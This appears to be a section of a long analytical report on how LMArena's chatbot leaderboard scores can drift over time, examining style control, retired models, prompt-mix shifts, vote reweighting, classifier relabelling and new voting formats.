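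In *RSI Arena*, an AI agent trained a chatbot in two stages and received the votes on the first version before starting the second stage. The chatbot's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its style-controlled score, which should already adjust for length, went from 207 points below NVIDIA's model to 35 below. Either the longer answers were much better or the adjustment is too small to account for how much voters dislike very short ones. Length can't be the only thing voters noticed, though, because another chatbot gained 98 points while its answers stayed about as long as before.

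Liu (2026) took a less favourable view of the voters. Liu analysed about 98,000 battles from LMArena's July 2025 data release and tried to predict the winners from 11 features of style, without using the meaning of the text. Given a random win and a random loss, the predictions ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu then looked only at battles between models with similar overall win rates. For these, predictions based on which models were competing scored 53%, barely better than guessing, while predictions based on style scored 58.5%. Liu concluded that formatting decides the winner when models are evenly matched.

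That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Two models can be equally good on average while one gives the better answer to a particular prompt, and that answer may also be better organised. Liu's figures do show that differences between models account for much of the apparent effect of length. In the close battles, the coefficient for word count fell by 76%, from 0.58 to 0.14. Zilinskas and colleagues found the same pattern for bold text. An extra standard deviation of bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning before they accounted for the models and 11.0% higher odds afterwards.

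What counts as style is also partly a matter of judgment. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and Markdown. Its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to appear, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful thought. But some models take longer because they work through a problem before answering. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length fell from second place to seventh. This adjustment makes sense if users were merely impressed by the delay, but not if the extra reasoning gave them better answers.

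Only an experiment could separate the two explanations, for instance by showing voters the same answer with and without bold text and lists. Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one in autumn 2026. Until someone runs it, their advice to publish both rankings side by side seems right. A large gap between a model's two scores means that much of its position comes from features that go with length and formatting, but it doesn't show whether voters were wrong to reward those features.

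### One taste for style across all years

Style control adjusts for differences in length and formatting between answers, but not for changes in who votes. Preferences about style could differ between hobbyists in 2023 and everyday users in 2026, and the regression has no term for the voter. Fitting a single coefficient for length to votes from several years treats voters' preference for length as constant over that period.

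If voters' taste for length changed over the years, the adjustment can introduce an error. Suppose that writing answers one standard deviation longer than an opponent's raised a model's score by 60 points in 2024 but only 20 in 2026, and that a single fit over both years estimates the effect at 40. Two equally strong models always write answers that much longer than their opponents', but one was on the site only in 2024 and the other only in 2026. The fit deducts 40 points from each, which is 20 too few for the 2024 model and 20 too many for the 2026 model. Their adjusted scores end up 40 points apart.

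LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* (2025) reports that the coefficients were "fairly stable" over time. It supports this with a plot of the coefficients on recent data, but no statistical test. The analysis as a whole covers 17 April to 25 July 2025, and the plot shows no obvious break around 27 May, when LMArena launched its new voting page. But 100 days of data from 2025 can't show that voters had the same taste in 2023 or kept it until 2026.

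The published coefficient for length was 0.249 in August 2024 and 0.238 in April 2025, a difference of 2 points on the Arena scale. But if each fit used all the votes collected up to its date, many of the same votes went into both, and the coefficient would hardly change even if new voters had different tastes. The April fit also included tone and emoji, which could have changed the length coefficient slightly.

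Compar:IA offers some indirect evidence over a longer period, from its launch in October 2024 to July 2026. Zilinskas and colleagues recalculated the uncertainty of their results by drawing whole weeks at random instead of single battles. If the effect of bold text had varied greatly from week to week, the interval should have widened a lot, but it widened only a little, from 16.0–22.4% to 15.2–23.6%. This makes large swings unlikely, but the team didn't estimate a trend.

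The two rounds of *RSI Arena*, less than two weeks apart in October 2026, produced quite different coefficients. A typical difference in length was worth 29 points in the first round and 68 in the second. Bold text was worth 39 points in the first and slightly less than zero in the second. With only 795 and 1,096 votes, both changes could be due to chance, and the chatbots had also changed between rounds. Tracking voters' taste month by month will take far more votes.

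Even a real change in a coefficient wouldn't prove that voters' tastes had changed. In the French data, bold text went with 30.1% higher odds of winning when the user had asked one question, but only 7.4% when the conversation had continued. The estimates also differed by subject, from 15.0% for education to 63.7% for politics, though those for smaller subjects are uncertain. If the share of longer conversations rose from a tenth to a half and voters judged each kind of conversation exactly as before, the overall figure would still fall from about 28% to 18%. On a chart, this composition change would look the same as voters losing interest in bold text. The length coefficient could also shrink because newer models write more, if length counts for less once answers are long.

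A better model would estimate a separate coefficient for each period, say each quarter:

log-odds that A wins = a − b + γ(quarter) × z

In the example above, the fit would deduct 60 points from the 2024 model and 20 from the 2026 model, leaving them equal. It would also show directly whether length had become more or less important. LMArena has released Arena-Rank, the code behind its leaderboards, which can handle additional terms of this kind. To distinguish changes in taste from changes in the prompt mix, the fit would also need separate coefficients for different kinds of prompt, each estimated from fewer votes.

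Separate coefficients would still correct only for tastes in the features that Arena measures. If visitors began checking facts as carefully as LMSYS's graduate students did, accurate models would win more often even when both answers had the same length and formatting, and the regression would attribute those extra wins to the models.

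## The 2025 dispute over retired models

Changes in voters and prompts would distort a ranking less if every model stayed on the site, because all of them would face the same changes. But most models eventually leave. In April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that these departures make Chatbot Arena's rankings unreliable. Shivalika Singh of Cohere Labs, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, led the team of 13, which included researchers from Princeton and Stanford. Cohere has its own models on the leaderboard, and the team acknowledges that the experience of submitting them prompted the study. Most of the debate that followed was about private testing and favouritism, but retirement affects every comparison between years.

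### Models that stopped collecting votes

Arena can't keep collecting votes on every model. The team counted 243 public models between January 2024 and April 2025, which makes 29,403 possible pairs. A hundred battles for each pair would take 2.9 million votes, and LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported just over 3 million votes in the site's first two years.

In March 2024, LMSYS published a policy that let it remove a model from the leaderboard a month after the model went offline. It said this was for accuracy, since the ranking relies on live comparisons. A later version also let the site retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" more than three companies offered a strictly better model at the same price or less. Singh's team complained that outsiders could not check such a rule, partly because "and/or" leaves it unclear whether one condition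 is enough.

The site's code listed 47 models as retired, but the team found that 205 of the 243 public models took part in ten or fewer battles on average between 3 March and 23 April 2025. The paper calls all 205 "silently deprecated", meaning that the site had cut their appearances to nearly zero without telling anyone. That count is probably too high, because 205 and 47 add up to more than 243. The paper's percentages for each type of licence are consistent only if 205 is the number of all inactive models, of which 38 were on the official list and 167 were not. Even so, more than two thirds of the public models had dropped out without an announcement.

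Among open models, whose weights anyone can download, 88% to 89% were inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. Some of these models may have stopped appearing without anyone deciding to retire them. The site showed new and top-ranked models more often, which left fewer battles for the rest. On 28 February 2025, a preview of GPT-4.5 dated 27 February appeared in 34 of the 100 battles the team sampled. Claude 3 Opus, by then about a year old, never appeared in more than 3 of 175 battles.

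While these models were inactive, the mix of prompts changed. Languages other than English made up 23.9% of prompts in April 2023 and 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site opened a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. The later figures are less certain because the public data ended in August 2024, and after that the team had only battles involving Cohere's models. Arena's figures also show growing shares of mathematics, coding and longer conversations. Because the ranking differs by language, a shift of this size could plausibly change which models do well.

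### A chain across two years

Retirement becomes a problem when the only link between two models is a chain of shared opponents that spans several years. Suppose model A leads model B by 50 points in 2023 and is then retired. B stays on the site, and in 2025 a new model, C, leads B by 100 points. A and C were never compared directly, so C's lead over A is calculated as the difference between those two leads, or 50 points.

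That would be right if A's lead over B were the same in both years. But suppose B handles Russian and long coding tasks better than A, and these have become so common that A would trail B by 30 points on the 2025 prompts. C's true lead over A would then be 130 points, and C would win 68% of their battles instead of the 57% the leaderboard implies.

The error can also go the other way. If A was especially good at the kinds of prompt that became common, it might lead B by 90 points in 2025, and C's true lead over A would be only 10. C's fitted lead over A would be 50 in both cases, because no vote from 2025 involves A.

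In practice, A will have been compared with many models that stayed on the leaderboard, and the fit combines all of these chains. Combining them evens out the quirks of particular opponents, but it doesn't remove errors that the chains share. A change in the prompt mix, for example, affects every chain that crosses the same period. Errors can also build up over several generations of models. If a comparison between 2023 and 2026 depends on four links, each wrong by 20 points in the same direction, it will be wrong by 80 points.

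This matters for Arena's chart of the top five models, which shows scores rising by nearly 500 points. Arena called this rise a "march of progress". A gap of that size implies that the recent leaders would beat the early ones in about 95% of battles, but votes can't directly confirm this for early leaders that were retired before the recent ones arrived.

### Two simulations

*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates the same mechanism with four models and two kinds of task. The team chose the win rates below. Where they add up to less than 100%, the rest are ties.

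| Pair | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 40–50 | 50–30 |
| A against C | 40–60 | 50–30 |
| A against D | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| B against C | 70–30 | 60–40 |
| B against D | 90–10 | 20–80 |
| C against D | 70–30 | 10–90 |

The simulation ran for 2,000 battles, dominated by Task 1 in the first half and shifting towards Task 2 in the second. In one version all four models stayed to the end, and in the other D retired halfway through. The team fitted Bradley–Terry scores with Chatbot Arena's published code. Retiring D lowered A and D in the ranking and raised B and C.

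The table shows why. D is poor at Task 1 but easily beats B and C at Task 2, and it retired before Task 2 became common. B and C therefore avoided most of the battles they would have lost to it, while A, the only model that could usually beat D at Task 2, missed out on easy wins. The same pattern appears in a simplified calculation in which each half consists of a single task and every pair meets equally often. The order is A, B, D, C if D stays and B, A, C, D if it retires, so A swaps places with B, and C with D.

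The team treats the ranking without retirement as the true one, but it is true only as an average over the two tasks. In the simplified calculation, the order is B, C, A, D on Task 1 alone and A, D, B, C on Task 2 alone, so the pooled order doesn't describe either task. Keeping every model on the site would make their scores comparable, but they would still mix old and new conditions.

The win rates are also extreme. B goes from 382 Arena points ahead of D to 241 behind when the task changes. The simulation shows that retiring models can reorder a ranking, but not how much it has reordered the real leaderboard. Measuring that would require bringing retired models back and collecting new votes on them, as LMSYS did in 2023 with the March version of GPT-4.

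The second simulation kept the models' strengths constant and varied which models were paired. Seven models had true ratings from 1,000 to 1,450 and played 2,000 battles in total. The fitted ranking matched the true order when any model could be paired with any other, but the four weakest models came out in the wrong order when the team restricted the pairings so that the network of comparisons was no longer connected.

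A mathematical result from 1957 explains this. Bradley–Terry scores have a unique, finite solution only if every way of dividing the models into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. If two groups never meet, one could add 300 points to every model in the first group without changing any predicted result. A program may still print scores, but its settings will determine the gap between the groups.

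For example, suppose the three strongest models in the simulation, rated 1,450, 1,390 and 1,250, were never compared with the other four, the best of which was rated 1,200. A program that starts every model at the same rating would leave both groups with the same average. The 1,450 model and the 1,200 model would each end up about 87 points above that average, so the leaderboard would show them as equals.

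The team warned that Chatbot Arena's network could break up in this way, but it didn't show that this had happened. Retiring a model stops new votes on it but doesn't delete the old ones. Arena confirmed in August 2025 that battles against models no longer shown on the leaderboard still count towards the scores of the models that are shown. The network stays connected as long as each generation of models overlaps with the next. The more realistic danger is the one in the first simulation, where the network stays connected but some of its links date from a time when people asked for different things.

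Arena argues for keeping the old battles because they carry information about the models' strengths and make the scores less variable. This is correct if strengths stay constant. If they change, the old votes make current scores partly reflect past conditions, and the confidence intervals narrow around a slightly wrong value.

### Training on Arena's prompts

Retired models are no longer tested on current prompts. The team also looked at models that may already have been trained on them. A company that hosts its own model for the site receives every prompt sent to that model. If another firm hosts the model, the developer could request only 20% of the data from that model's battles. The team estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the site's test prompts and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

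These prompts are useful partly because people repeat themselves, so a developer with one month's prompts already has some of the next month's. Cohere's models received 197,217 single-question prompts from the site between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates within each month cut the number by a fifth on average, and 7.3% of the December prompts came up again word for word in January.

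To measure the benefit, the team trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. Each version answered 500 difficult English prompts from ArenaHard, a test set that Chatbot Arena's organisers built from visitors' questions. GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. The team also tested the three versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

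| Share of Arena data in training | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate against Llama rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, which the paper describes as a relative improvement of 112%. On the Arena scale, this takes the model from 205 points behind Llama to level with it, with no gain in general knowledge.

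Arena objected that the result is not evidence about human votes on the live site, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge. The team had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Chatbot Arena's. But a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts, so 112% is not a reliable estimate of the gain in votes. MMLU is also a narrow check, because a model can make real improvements in answering people's questions without scoring higher on multiple choice.

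The experiment does show that a model can gain a lot on Arena-style prompts while its general knowledge stays the same. A year earlier, LMSYS had given the risk of overfitting as its reason for sharing only a fifth of its data. If developers have used such data more since 2023, part of the rise in scores reflects a better fit to the site's visitors and their questions, and readers who treat the scores as a measure of general quality will overestimate progress.

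Retirement can have the opposite effect, making a leaderboard understate progress. In the example with A, B and C, the leaderboard gave C a lead of 50 points when its true lead on the 2025 prompts was 130. The same chart may contain both errors, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Arena's reply

The organisers published a detailed reply and said they had shared their objections with Singh's team. Some of their corrections are persuasive. They disputed a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because the lower one excludes models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose licence carries conditions. The current text of the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%.

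The sharpest disagreement was about private testing. Developers could test unreleased models on the site under code names, and the team found 27 such models from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4's release. If a company tests many variants and publishes only the best score, luck inflates that score. The paper's simulation put the advantage at about 50 points for 20 variants, while its summary gives about 100 points for 10. Arena called the simulation arbitrary because the result depends on how much the team assumed the variants differ. Arena's own analysis found an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

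The two sides were partly measuring different things. The paper's formula gives a gain of about 18 points for 50 identical variants, which is not far from Arena's figure, but about 56 if the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Arena argues in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that a truly better variant deserves its higher score, and that helping developers find it is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is a fair point about any single ranking, but it is less reassuring for comparisons over time, because a model chosen from 27 variants using Arena's own votes has had a kind of tuning that a model submitted once in 2023 did not.

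Arena was also right about an experiment in which Cohere submitted the same model twice and received scores of 1,052 and 1,069. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the difference is well within chance. Arena also denied favouring large companies. It wrote that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Willison was disappointed that the organisers' first responses on social media didn't address what he considered the central problem, that companies could withhold the scores of their weaker variants.

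In its reply, Arena disputes none of the findings on retirement and doesn't mention either simulation. Singh, Nan and colleagues still included both simulations in their slides for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Arena did promise to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark those it had retired. According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a public list has recorded every model retired from battles since 15 June 2025. Readers can use the list to at least see which scores rest entirely on old votes.

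Arena also promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 votes had come in after release. In September 2025 it went further and began tagging as "preliminary" any model that it had tested anonymously before release.

The reply confirmed that the site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of April 2026, says that public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments such as extra battles for new and leading models. At least one model in every battle must be public, and in at least 20% of battles both must be. The site may still retire a model when its series has a newer one or when several companies offer cheaper and better ones. Singh's team had proposed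 retiring the weakest 30% of models in each of three groups (proprietary, open-weight and open-source), so that no group would lose a larger share than the others, but the policy has no such rule.

### What reweighting repairs

Arena made the change that affected scores most directly on 23 July 2025, when it began to weight each battle in inverse proportion to how often the two models had met. It explained that new models start with few votes and that retired models can't collect any more. Suppose A has met B 9,000 times and C 1,000 times. Without weights, A's score depends mostly on its results against B. Weighting makes each battle against C count nine times as much as one against B, so both opponents have equal influence on A's score.

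If the Bradley–Terry model described the votes perfectly, unequal numbers of battles would make some scores less precise but wouldn't push them up or down. The weights matter because Bradley–Terry is only approximate, especially for close relatives such as the two Llama 3 models. Showing such a pair very often would distort both scores, and reweighting limits that distortion. It also makes the scores vary more, so the confidence intervals became wider and more models now share a rank.

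Reweighting the votes can't fix the link between the 2023 and 2025 rankings. The link depends on two observed gaps, A's lead of 50 over B and C's lead of 100 over B, and the fit can match both exactly. C's lead over A therefore comes out at 50, whether the first gap comes from 500 votes or 50,000 and however each vote is weighted. How A would do on the 2025 prompts is unknown and can't be determined from the 2023 votes under any weighting.

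The weights don't fully solve the problem even when a pair has met under both sets of conditions. Suppose A and B fought 2,000 battles in 2023, with A 50 points ahead, and another 200 in 2025, with A 30 points behind. Pooling the votes gives A a lead of 43 points, and giving every battle between the two the same weight leaves it at 43, because the old votes outnumber the new ones. Giving each year equal influence would reduce the lead to 10 points, but Arena's description of its method mentions only how often battles appear, not when they took place.

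Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, nevertheless states that reweighting keeps the scores "unbiased" whatever chance the site gives each model of being drawn. This is defensible for models that all have some chance of being drawn for the same visitors and prompts. But a retired model has no chance of being drawn for today's prompts, and because reweighting divides by that chance, it would require dividing by zero.

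Outsiders could measure how much this matters if they had the full record of which models were compared and when. In mid-2025 LMArena promised to share every vote behind the public leaderboard from 1 July. Under its current policy, it promises only "a fraction" of the data. LMArena's Arena-Rank code includes the reweighting, so anyone with dated votes could also try weighting them by year.

New battles between old and current models would be better evidence, if the old models can still run. Under the current policy, a company has to keep a listed model available for only 30 days after launch, and a proprietary model may become permanently unavailable once its maker withdraws it. Arena could bring back an open-weight model at any time, because its weights remain public. By spring 2025, almost nine in ten open-weight models had stopped appearing in battles.

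## New users, new prompts and new ways of voting, 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, a few weeks after *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, LMArena opened a new website, and its user base began to grow much faster. The site had collected just over 3 million votes in its first two years. In January 2026, LMArena reported 50 million more since the previous May, or roughly 200,000 a day, about a hundred times the pace of early 2024. Angelopoulos reports in *$100M in eight months* that by mid-2026 the site had passed 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, and had more than 10 million visitors a month.

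Votes from the first two years now make up less than 4% of the total. The newer figures also cover images, video, web design and search, so the text leaderboard has grown less than the total.

LMArena also reported that its community had grown more than 25-fold within a year. If so, at most one in 25 of its users at the end of that year could have been there at the start. In a press release from the same month, LMArena counted over 5 million monthly users in 150 countries, but such counts don't show what work the new users did or how much they already knew about chatbots. The site has collected about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so its voters may still differ from its visitors, as in 2023.

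### The decline of English

Much of the shift away from English happened before this growth.

| Period | What the figure counts | Share in English |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to January 2024 | Conversations | 77% |
| May 2023 to August 2024 | Votes on pairs of frozen models | 57% |
| January 2025 | Prompts | 56.5% |
| Late May to July 2025 | First votes in each session on the new website | Slightly over half |

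The 57% comes from the log that Chen and colleagues analysed, in which 716,620 of 1,260,967 votes were on English prompts. Voters cast 92% of all votes in the log in 2024. If English made up 77% of the remaining 8%, its share in 2024 was about 55%, so most of the decline must have happened around the start of that year. The rows measure different things, so a difference of two or three points between them means little. But the new website can't have caused the fall in English from three quarters to little more than half, because it opened a year later.

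### How many prompts are new

In *How Many User Prompts are New?*, Dunlap, Lu and colleagues studied 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. They compared each prompt with earlier ones by meaning, using the same kind of numerical representation as LMSYS's topic analysis. They counted two prompts as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.7 out of a maximum of 1, a threshold they chose by reading examples.

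On a given day, about 75% of prompts were not similar to any submitted on an earlier day. The share started at 100%, because the first prompts had no earlier ones to match, and later settled between 70% and 80%.

Variations of "hi" accounted for 2.1% of the data. Visitors also liked questions that chatbots were known to get wrong, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry" or whether 9.11 is larger than 9.8. In the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, so many people asked about strawberries that the share of new prompts dropped sharply. Others submitted the same question several times in a day to compare different models' answers. Leaving out these repeats raised the share of unique prompts from 65% to 80%.

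The team also found that less than 1% of the prompts appeared in widely used benchmarks, so a model that has memorised benchmark answers gains little on the site. This is a strength of live voting, but it doesn't show that the prompt mix is stable. If every visitor asked a different question about Python, all the prompts would be new but the mix would never change. The share of new prompts might still be 75% if visitors moved from Python to tax law.

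A high share of new prompts makes it harder to compare years, because old and new models have answered few of the same prompts. The prompts that recur most are riddles like the strawberry question, which developers have had good reason to get their models to answer correctly.

### Harder prompts, more coding

In July 2025 LMArena released about 140,000 conversations and compared the prompts from its new website with those from the old one. Coding and "hard" prompts had increased substantially, while maths, creative writing and instruction following had declined. The decline in maths reversed its earlier growth. A prompt counts as hard if it meets at least six of seven criteria, including specificity, domain knowledge and complexity. About a third of prompts qualified as hard.

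LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, published in November 2025, added a narrower category. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, reads each prompt without the answers and judges whether it reflects the reasoning of an expert in the field. It tagged 5.5% of all prompts as expert-level. Most of these were also hard prompts, and the rest were typically advanced questions on non-technical subjects.

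The tag describes the question, and the person who asked it need not be an expert. One prompt with the tag is a request for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist, which could have come from an economist or from a student doing homework. LMArena reports that the daily share of expert prompts stayed "non-negligible" as the user base grew, which is weaker than saying that it stayed constant.

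LMArena also sorted prompts into 23 occupational fields, adapted from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' classification. Software accounted for about 28% of prompts, writing and literature for 25%, and the sciences for 17%. A prompt can belong to several fields or to none.

The share of difficult prompts affects the gaps between models' scores as well as their order. LMArena took equal numbers of votes from all prompts, hard prompts and expert prompts, and found gaps of 56, 66 and 84 points, respectively, between the first and thirtieth models. The gap was therefore about 50% larger on expert prompts than on the general mix. If visitors started asking more expert questions, the gaps at the top could widen without any change in the models. The order would also change, since GPT-4o scored much lower on the expert leaderboard than on the general one, while Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 scored higher.

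### When the labels change

The steep fall in instruction-following prompts that LMArena described in July 2025 came largely from a new classifier rather than from a change in visitors. LMArena had replaced Llama 3 70B, the model that assigned categories to prompts, with DeepSeek-V3.

LMArena chose the new model by testing several candidates on a small set of prompts that four larger models had labelled. It counted a prompt as belonging to a category if at least two of the four had put it there. For instruction following, DeepSeek-V3 had much higher precision (a larger share of the prompts it tagged belonged in the category) but lower recall (it missed more of the prompts that belonged).

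The share of prompts that a classifier tags depends on both kinds of error:

share tagged = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the true share of the category, r is the recall, and f is the fraction of other prompts that the classifier tags by mistake. Suppose 300 of 1,000 prompts are really about following instructions. A lenient classifier finds 270 of them and wrongly adds 130 others, so the chart shows 40%. A strict one finds 210 and wrongly adds 20, so the chart shows 23%. If the strict classifier replaced the lenient one while the true share rose from 30% to 35%, the chart would show a fall from 40% to 26%.

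The surest way to tell a real change in prompts from a change in labelling is to run one classifier over the prompts from both periods. LMSYS did this for the difficulty tags in its 2023–2024 log, using one language model to label every prompt against the same written criteria. If the results show no difference between the old and recent prompts, only the labelling changed. Researchers can also check a sample by hand, since a classifier may make more mistakes on newer kinds of prompt or in other languages.

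Without the old prompts, the timing of a shift can suggest whether the classifier or the public changed. A new classifier causes a sudden shift on the day it comes into use and doesn't affect measures such as prompt length and the number of turns. A change in the public usually takes longer and shows up in several measures at once.

LMArena's explanation covers only instruction following, but its description suggests that the same model assigns other categories too. If so, relabelling may also partly explain the growth in hard prompts and the decline in maths and creative writing.

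On 16 October 2025 Arena removed prompts from the coding category that merely resembled code, such as text with Markdown formatting. The July analysis of growth in coding predates this correction, so its coding count may include some of that text. Arena applied the new rule to old data as well, which makes the current category consistent over time. However, a coding leaderboard saved in September 2025 uses a different set of prompts from one recalculated today for the same date.

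### Follow-up votes on the new website

LMArena's new website, which opened in May 2025, worked better on phones but still lacked some features, so LMArena kept the old one running beside it. Comparing votes from the two sites therefore means comparing different pages, different periods and possibly different groups of people.

The new site also changed what visitors could vote on. The old site let a visitor continue a conversation with two models and then vote once, while the new one lets the visitor continue after voting, with two newly drawn models. Each new model receives the winning answer in its conversation history. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each instead receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen.

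About 70% of votes were the first in their session, an average of 1.4 votes per session. One session had 118 votes. LMArena excluded follow-up votes from its prompt statistics so that long sessions would not dominate, but all follow-up votes count toward the leaderboard.

When LMArena added these votes to the first votes, all the Gemini models lost points, as did OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick gained. The Gemini results suggest that one reason is whose answer the model had to build on. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in the second vote of a session than in the first, but the drop was much smaller if the earlier answer came from another Gemini model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash it was smaller still. OpenAI's models showed no such consistent pattern.

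Since May 2025, a model's score has partly measured how well it continues a conversation that another model began. If a model leads its rival by 20 points in first votes and trails by 10 in later ones, and 70% of the votes are first votes, its pooled lead is about 11 points. A model that left the site before May 2025 has votes only from conversations in which it wrote every previous answer itself.

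### The "nano-banana" crowd

In August 2025 a new Google image model, tested on LMArena under the code name "nano-banana", brought in more votes than the site had collected in its first two years. LMArena's *What is Nano Banana?* reports that it brought in over 5 million votes, more than 2.5 million of them for this model alone. It led the image-editing leaderboard by 171 points, the largest lead in the site's history, which corresponds to winning 73% of battles against the second-place model.

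Many of the newcomers asked for images from models that could not create them. On 2 September Arena reported that users had made such requests on its vision leaderboard, where models answer questions about images. It added a language model to filter them out. Six days later it introduced a filter for the same kind of request on the text leaderboard.

Without the filters, such requests could easily look like standard drift. A visitor who asks for a drawing may well press "both are bad" if neither chatbot can draw. The share of those votes would then rise even though nobody had become stricter.

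Image leaderboards have a related problem on a smaller scale. Arena listed OpenAI's gpt-image-2 in April 2026 and updated its score two weeks later to reflect the site's "full user base", which implies that the first score came from only some users.

### Changes in which votes count

Arena made several other changes to its filters between July 2025 and January 2026:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | A language model identifies prompts that try to make a chatbot reveal its name; these account for under 4% of votes |
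| 17 September 2025 | Arena removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns |
| 4 October 2025 | Arena removes battles in which a model met itself |
| 13 January 2026 | Arena applies its filters more consistently to all votes and extends the removal of duplicates to text-to-image and video |

The September filter deserves the most attention in a comparison over time. Arena said it aimed to remove people who vote arbitrarily, but it did not disclose how it identified them or how many votes were affected. If the filter works like the 2024 method, it may also remove honest newcomers with different tastes, a sizeable risk after the community grew 25-fold in a year. Arena wrote that the January overhaul changed its rankings only minimally, though models with few votes could shift more.

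Arena's video leaderboards are the clearest case of a change in who may vote. When they opened in August 2025, people used them through a public Discord server, where they could also vote on clips that others had requested. Arena published one ranking based on all anonymous votes and another based only on votes from the users who wrote the prompts.

It later moved the service to its own website, where only a prompt's author can vote, and on 10 March 2026 it dropped the separate author ranking as unnecessary. An onlooker can judge which clip looks better, but the author also knows what the clip was supposed to show. A model that makes beautiful videos but follows only half the instructions would do better with onlookers than with authors, so its score could fall after the move even if voters' tastes had not changed.

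### Battles inside ordinary chats

In spring 2026, text voting went through its largest change since the new website launched. LMArena used to exclude direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model picked by name, from its leaderboards because the models were not anonymous.

In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles. A user who has been chatting with one model gets the next reply from two randomly drawn models, side by side, and can choose one or skip. On 12 May Arena started counting these choices, and over the following month it gradually added the ones it had collected since March. A model on the site that spring could therefore gain or lose points from votes already two months old.

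Arena gave two reasons to welcome the new votes. They increase the daily total, so confidence intervals shrink and ranks settle sooner, and they come from people in the middle of a task. The prompts are longer and harder than those in ordinary battles, involve more coding and instruction following, and continue an existing conversation. The votes therefore probably better reflect how people use chatbots. The new votes also change the mix of prompts, and Arena has not published what share of all votes now comes from direct chat.

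Arena found two biases in these votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same developer as the model in the earlier turns. Arena corrected for both on its text, vision, search and document leaderboards by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry regression, much as style control does for length. In simplified form:

log-odds that A wins = a − b + δ × direct + σ × same

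The variable "direct" is 1 for a battle inside a direct chat and 0 otherwise. Since A is always the model on the left, δ measures the advantage of that position. A natural coding for "same" is +1 if only A shares a developer with the model that wrote the earlier turns, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise.

#### The left-hand position

The bias towards the left has little effect on the ranking if the site assigns the sides at random, because every model then spends half its battles on the left and the advantage nearly cancels out. Suppose the left position is worth 28 points, so that the model on the left wins 54% of battles between equal models. A model with a true lead of 100 points would win 64.0% of its battles without the bias. With the bias, it wins 67.6% on the left and 60.2% on the right, which averages to 63.9%.

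The reason for the bias matters more. Someone who wants to get back to work may click on the first answer without reading the second. If 8% of people did this and everyone else judged on merit, equal models would again split 54 to 46 in favour of the left. But the careless clicks would also make the better model's lead look smaller. The model with the true lead of 100 points would win 66.9% of votes from the left and 58.9% from the right, and the regression with the position term would put its lead at about 92. The estimate falls short because a constant term can remove a tilt that all voters share but can't replace the judgments that careless voters never made. Arena had described the bias as new in the direct-chat data, which fits the idea that people whose chat is interrupted vote less carefully than people who came to vote.

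#### The developer of the earlier turns

An advantage for models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier turns does not cancel out, because visitors choose which models to chat with. Suppose 40% of direct chats are with one popular company's models and almost none are with a small rival's, and that a model gains 30 points when it continues a conversation started by a model from the same developer. If the two companies' models are equally strong, the popular company's model will appear to lead by about 12 points in these battles. The added term removes this lead.

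How often this happens also depends on which models visitors can choose. Arena's *Certain models not accessible in Direct or Side-by-Side modes* (2026) announced in March that another experiment had temporarily removed some models from direct chat for some users. The mix of developers in the earlier turns therefore depended partly on Arena's own tests.

Using a single term σ assumes that the advantage is equal for all developers. LMArena's analysis of follow-up votes from 2025 suggests that it isn't. Gemini models clearly did better after other Gemini models, while the results for OpenAI were mixed. Suppose the true advantage is 50 points for one developer and 10 for another, and the regression estimates 30 for both. In battles that continue a conversation with the same developer's model, the correction would be 20 points too small for the first developer's models and 20 points too large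 for the second's. Separate terms for each developer would fix this, but the estimates would be less certain.

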